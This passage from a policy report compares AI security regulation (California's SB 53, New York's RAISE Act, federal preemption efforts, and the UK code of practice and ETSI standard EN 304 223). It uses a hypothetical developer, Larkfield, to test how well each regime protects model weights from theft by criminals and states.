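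The case for disclosure is also weaker for theft than for some other dangers of AI. Nobody had much evidence in 2025 about how often models would help people build weapons, so it made sense to collect some before writing rules, but thieves and spies are much better understood. Even with a disclosure law, California could have required each company to state which of RAND's five categories of attacker its security is meant to stop, while letting the company choose the category. This would have added little to companies' work and made their frameworks far easier to compare. The EU Code's Security Goal works roughly this way but also sets a minimum.

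### The federal challenge

California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and New York's amended law takes effect in less than a month. Outsiders still cannot easily tell how well California's law works. The state's first annual summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, and it won't include thefts of model weights that hurt nobody. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law by 1 January 2027, but only to its definitions of the models and companies it covers.

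The larger uncertainty is whether the federal government will let these laws stand. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do so. On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

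The law firm Alston & Bird suggests that SB 53 could be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The law requires companies to publish risk assessments and plans that businesses traditionally keep internal. A law like SB 1047, which told companies to protect their weights, mostly regulated what they do. SB 53 relies on what they publish, which makes it lighter. That is the main attraction of disclosure, but it could also make the law easier to challenge.

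Congress could override (pre-empt) the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would very probably cover state requirements to secure unreleased weights. Large developers would instead have a federal duty to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

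The Senate draft that Stan described would also override state laws, but its duty of care would bring back something like SB 1047's "reasonable" protection. It would not mention advanced persistent threats unless the senators added that language. The three December bills would not override stronger state laws.

Six months after the executive order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite it. But if Congress suspended the state laws without replacing them, Larkfield's framework would become voluntary again, and the company could drop its promise about criminals without having to give any state a reason.

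## The UK code of practice and the ETSI standard, which set one baseline for every attacker

California and New York let each large developer write its own security promises and then hold the company to them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, instead sets out the practices for developers, but following them is voluntary. Because the code is a baseline, its practices don't vary with the attacker, and they vary little between defenders, from a frontier developer to a dental surgery with a booking chatbot.

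### From a consultation to a European standard

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted from 15 May to 9 August 2024 on a plan to publish a voluntary code and then take it to ETSI, a European standards body based in France, as the basis for a global standard. The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) explains that DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast.

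DSIT worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, to develop the Code, and published it on 31 January 2025. ETSI issued its version in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. On 8 December 2025, just over ten months after the Code came out, ETSI adopted a revised version as a European standard, EN 304 223, published as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

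The wording hardly changed between the UK Code and the ETSI standard. The European standard still contains a sentence from the British text about what "the voluntary Code" expects of people. DSIT had promised to update its Code to match ETSI's version, but in May 2026 the page for the UK government's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) still showed no change since publication. The delay makes little difference because the two documents are so similar.

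DSIT received 123 responses to the consultation. Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question, 80 per cent supported the plan and 11 per cent opposed it. Support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. Of those who answered the question about the level of detail, 45 per cent thought there was enough and 32 per cent did not. DSIT called the 45 per cent a majority, although it was less than half, and gave it as one reason for not adding more detailed requirements. It commissioned a separate implementation guide instead.

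A minority of respondents wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory. DSIT declined, citing support for its own plan. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62 per cent expected the Code to affect them financially, but very few gave figures.

### What the Code requires and what it only recommends

The Code has 13 principles, arranged in five phases from designing a system to disposing of it. ETSI's version has 72 items under these principles, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. Each principle applies mainly to certain groups. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators run one in their own organisation or for customers, and data custodians control the data a model uses. Larkfield belongs to all three because it trains its model, sells access to it and looks after its own training data.

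In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, so a "shall" binds only an organisation that wants to say it follows it. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 are only recommendations.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Review the analysis regularly and cover attacks specific to AI |
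| Testing | Put models through a security assessment before release | Use independent security testers |
| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for breaches |
| Suppliers | Investigate outside providers before using them | Ensure that they follow the Code |

Larkfield could therefore record an engineer copying the weights, never look at the record, and still meet every requirement on logging. DSIT wrote in its response that it had upgraded another provision, on continuously monitoring infrastructure, from "should" to "shall", but the published Code and the European standard both use "should".

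### Three provisions at work

Provision 3.1 requires developers and operators to "analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". This is the nearest the Code comes to specifying an attacker, and it leaves the choice of attacker to the organisation. The examples are all attack techniques, such as data poisoning and model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers), and they do not include theft of model weights.

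Larkfield's security team might list criminals, a bribed engineer and a foreign intelligence service, and must then decide what to do about each. The Code lets operators consider the cost of controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Larkfield could work out that strong protection would leave it $600 million a year worse off, accept the risk from spies and still comply. Its calculation would leave out the $4 billion a year that the protection would save everyone else. The EU Code would at least require Larkfield to plan for a criminal group and its own staff and to explain its reasoning to the AI Office, while the British one doesn't require it to show its analysis to any official.

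Under a related provision, a developer that finds a threat it can't resolve must tell the operators who use its model, and they must tell their users. Read literally, this would oblige Larkfield to warn its customers that it can't stop a foreign state from taking the weights. But the drafters probably had in mind flaws that expose the customers themselves, such as a model that strangers can manipulate, so Larkfield would have a decent argument for not giving this warning.

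Half a sentence in the Code deals specifically with weights. It requires developers to give "proportionate" protection to weights or training data that might need to stay secret. DSIT added this provision after the consultation. The Code doesn't specify what the protection should be proportionate to, which leaves the requirement open, like the "reasonable" protection in California's vetoed bill. Larkfield could measure the protection against the harm a theft might do, the price of the model or its own budget, and get very different answers.

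Other provisions do more to protect the weights. Larkfield must keep an inventory of its assets, which should turn up forgotten copies. It must also apply the principle of least privilege in its development environment, giving people only the access their work requires. Larkfield gave eighty engineers access because it made their work easier, and an auditor could fairly object that this doesn't mean they need it. If Larkfield had to cut the number to ten, a spy would have far fewer people to bribe.

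Provision 6.2 requires developers to have controls against attacks through an API, the connection that lets customers' software use a model. The Code's example is a limit on how fast anyone can send requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs ten million answers to imitate Larkfield's model by distillation, and that Larkfield allows each account 1,000 requests a day. The rival would need 27 years with one account, but only a day with 10,000. The limit would therefore stop a hobbyist but barely slow a company that can set up thousands of fake customer accounts. Larkfield can't sensibly decide how strict to make the limit without assuming a particular kind of attacker.

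### Why one baseline suits most organisations

Most organisations that use AI have nothing that a foreign intelligence service would spend millions of dollars to steal. A dental surgery, for example, needs to know that its supplier fixes security flaws and that its chatbot can reach only the patient records it needs. Choosing among RAND's attacker categories would waste its time. A common list of requirements also gives buyers terms to put in their contracts, which the recommendation about suppliers encourages them to do.

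The government can publish such a list without revealing intelligence or keeping a working version secret, either of which a design basis threat might require. It also doesn't have to revise the list whenever attackers improve. In April 2026 ministers wrote to business leaders about AI-driven attacks. According to wired-gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the AI Security Institute had found that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The government recommended the same steps as for traditional attacks. That was probably good advice for most firms, though the same precautions will stop a smaller share of attacks as attackers get better.

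An auditor can easily check some of the Code's requirements, such as whether Larkfield has an asset inventory, a training programme and a published policy for reporting flaws. ETSI also has a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard. But DSIT made other parts of the Code harder to check by trying to keep them flexible. For example, it removed specific time periods from the requirements on staff training, so the organisation must review its training only "regularly". It also deleted a provision so that the Code would stay relevant as technology changed.

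The Code never mentions encryption or a second proof of identity at login. These omissions are partly excusable because DSIT intended the Code to supplement a separate code for software suppliers and put more of the detail in the implementation guide. Even so, the Code is vaguer than the list of controls that Larkfield faced in the first example.

### Legal force and uptake

Becoming a European standard gave the text more prestige but didn't oblige any company to follow it. The September 2026 deadlines applied to national standards bodies, which had to publish or endorse the standard. Some European standards support a particular EU law, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with that law. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no directive or regulation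 that the standard supports.

A developer could still cite the standard in Europe, because signatories to the EU Code are asked to explain how far their security follows international standards. Larkfield could mention EN 304 223 in its Model Report, but it would also have to name the attackers its security is meant to stop.

The public reception was friendly, though much of it came from people with a stake in the project. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the standard, called it "an important step forward" in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, described the government's plans favourably in *Government responses to call for views*. The industry had little reason to oppose the document, which is free and voluntary and which it helped to write.

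Neither DSIT nor ETSI appears to have published how many organisations follow the text. Some respondents to the consultation wanted a certification scheme, and DSIT said only that it was continuing discussions with the certification sector. Without certificates, outsiders have little way of checking a company's claim to comply.

### A compliant company that loses its weights

Suppose Larkfield meets all 49 of the Code's requirements. It cuts access from eighty engineers to ten, trains them, logs what they do, limits requests through its API and writes a plan for dealing with incidents. It also follows the recommendations and hires independent testers, who find several flaws that Larkfield then fixes.

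A foreign intelligence service then spends a year targeting the company. It steals the weights by getting an agent hired into the group of ten or by using a zero-day on the server that holds them. Larkfield has complied with the Code before, during and after the theft. It has no duty under the Code to tell the government. It only has to have an incident plan, and it should support affected users.

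Most of the Code's practices belong in RAND's SL1 and SL2, the levels meant to stop amateurs and opportunistic professionals. They make theft harder for everyone, including states, but they aren't designed to withstand an attack by a hundred people working for a year. DSIT still deliberately included frontier AI in the Code's scope. The Code also covers systems that organisations build only for their own use, including the internal research models that the Pentagon's procurement law leaves out. For those models, the Code has a broader scope than some binding rules, but it is weaker than nearly all of them.

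### Has Britain asked more of frontier developers?

When DSIT launched the Code, it presented a stricter law as a separate project. In the foreword to the consultation response, the minister repeated a promise to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. A ministerial statement to Parliament called this "highly targeted legislation". Almost two years later, in November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, none of them specifically about stopping theft. The gaps include weak controls on models that companies use internally and no power to halt a release.

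Ministers became more open to legislation during 2026. In September, a government spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) said nobody should assume existing rules would always be sufficient. Howse reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

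Narayan's detailed plans, in the written statement to the Commons *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), were narrower. They focused on AI-driven attacks, incidents involving AI agents, and the testing of new models, and included no duty on developers to secure their weights. The government was considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and water supplies.

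A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If so, British officials could ask to see how Larkfield guards its weights, but they would still need a standard to judge it by, and the only British one is "proportionate" protection. The bill had not yet passed in late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

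Other ministers are more cautious. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The same argument would apply to a security duty, since most frontier developers keep their weights abroad and could decide to leave the British market rather than comply. The argument is less convincing for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

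Liability could eventually put more pressure on companies than any of this. In the October budget, the government promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this potentially a landmark shift for a country that has relied on voluntary codes. But the plan concerns harm from insecure products. If a spy copies Larkfield's weights, its customers' products keep working, and it isn't obvious who would sue.

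A research programme is the clearest sign that officials see the baseline as insufficient for weights. In January 2026 DSIT, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC asked companies and academics how to protect weights and other sensitive assets from "sophisticated attackers". The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists possible subjects including confidential computing, controls on copying weights, and better detection of data leaving through the fast links between AI chips. The government also asked who would buy such protection and how much investment the threat justifies. The programme imposes no duties, and the government, like American lawmakers before it, didn't define "sophisticated".

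### A floor and an added tier

Baselines and requirements based on named attackers are mostly compatible. A spy who has zero-days will still use a forgotten copy of the weights if there is one, so a developer preparing for states needs the asset inventory and the limits on access anyway. RAND's SAFE-AI proposal combines the two approaches, and the draft SL5 standard likewise builds on a general government catalogue.

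The British system already has room for another tier. DSIT's security codes start with advice for all organisations and become more specific to particular products as the risk increases. A further code could require the handful of frontier developers to stop RAND's OC3 or OC4 attackers, without changing the baseline for a dental surgery. The government would have to decide which developers the code covered and who would check them.

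The two approaches conflict in places. The baseline encourages openness because customers need to know about weaknesses in what they buy, but defence against a state sometimes requires secrecy. If Larkfield told every customer which attackers it can't stop, the attackers would find out too. An added tier would need to override the provision on unresolved threats, perhaps by having developers warn the NCSC instead of their customers.

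A larger danger is that companies will treat the baseline as enough. Larkfield could truthfully tell its customers, or a court, that it meets the European standard for AI security. An EU official who thought its protection inadequate would have to explain why a company that followed the recognised standard should have done more. The official could find some support in the standard's warning that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls.
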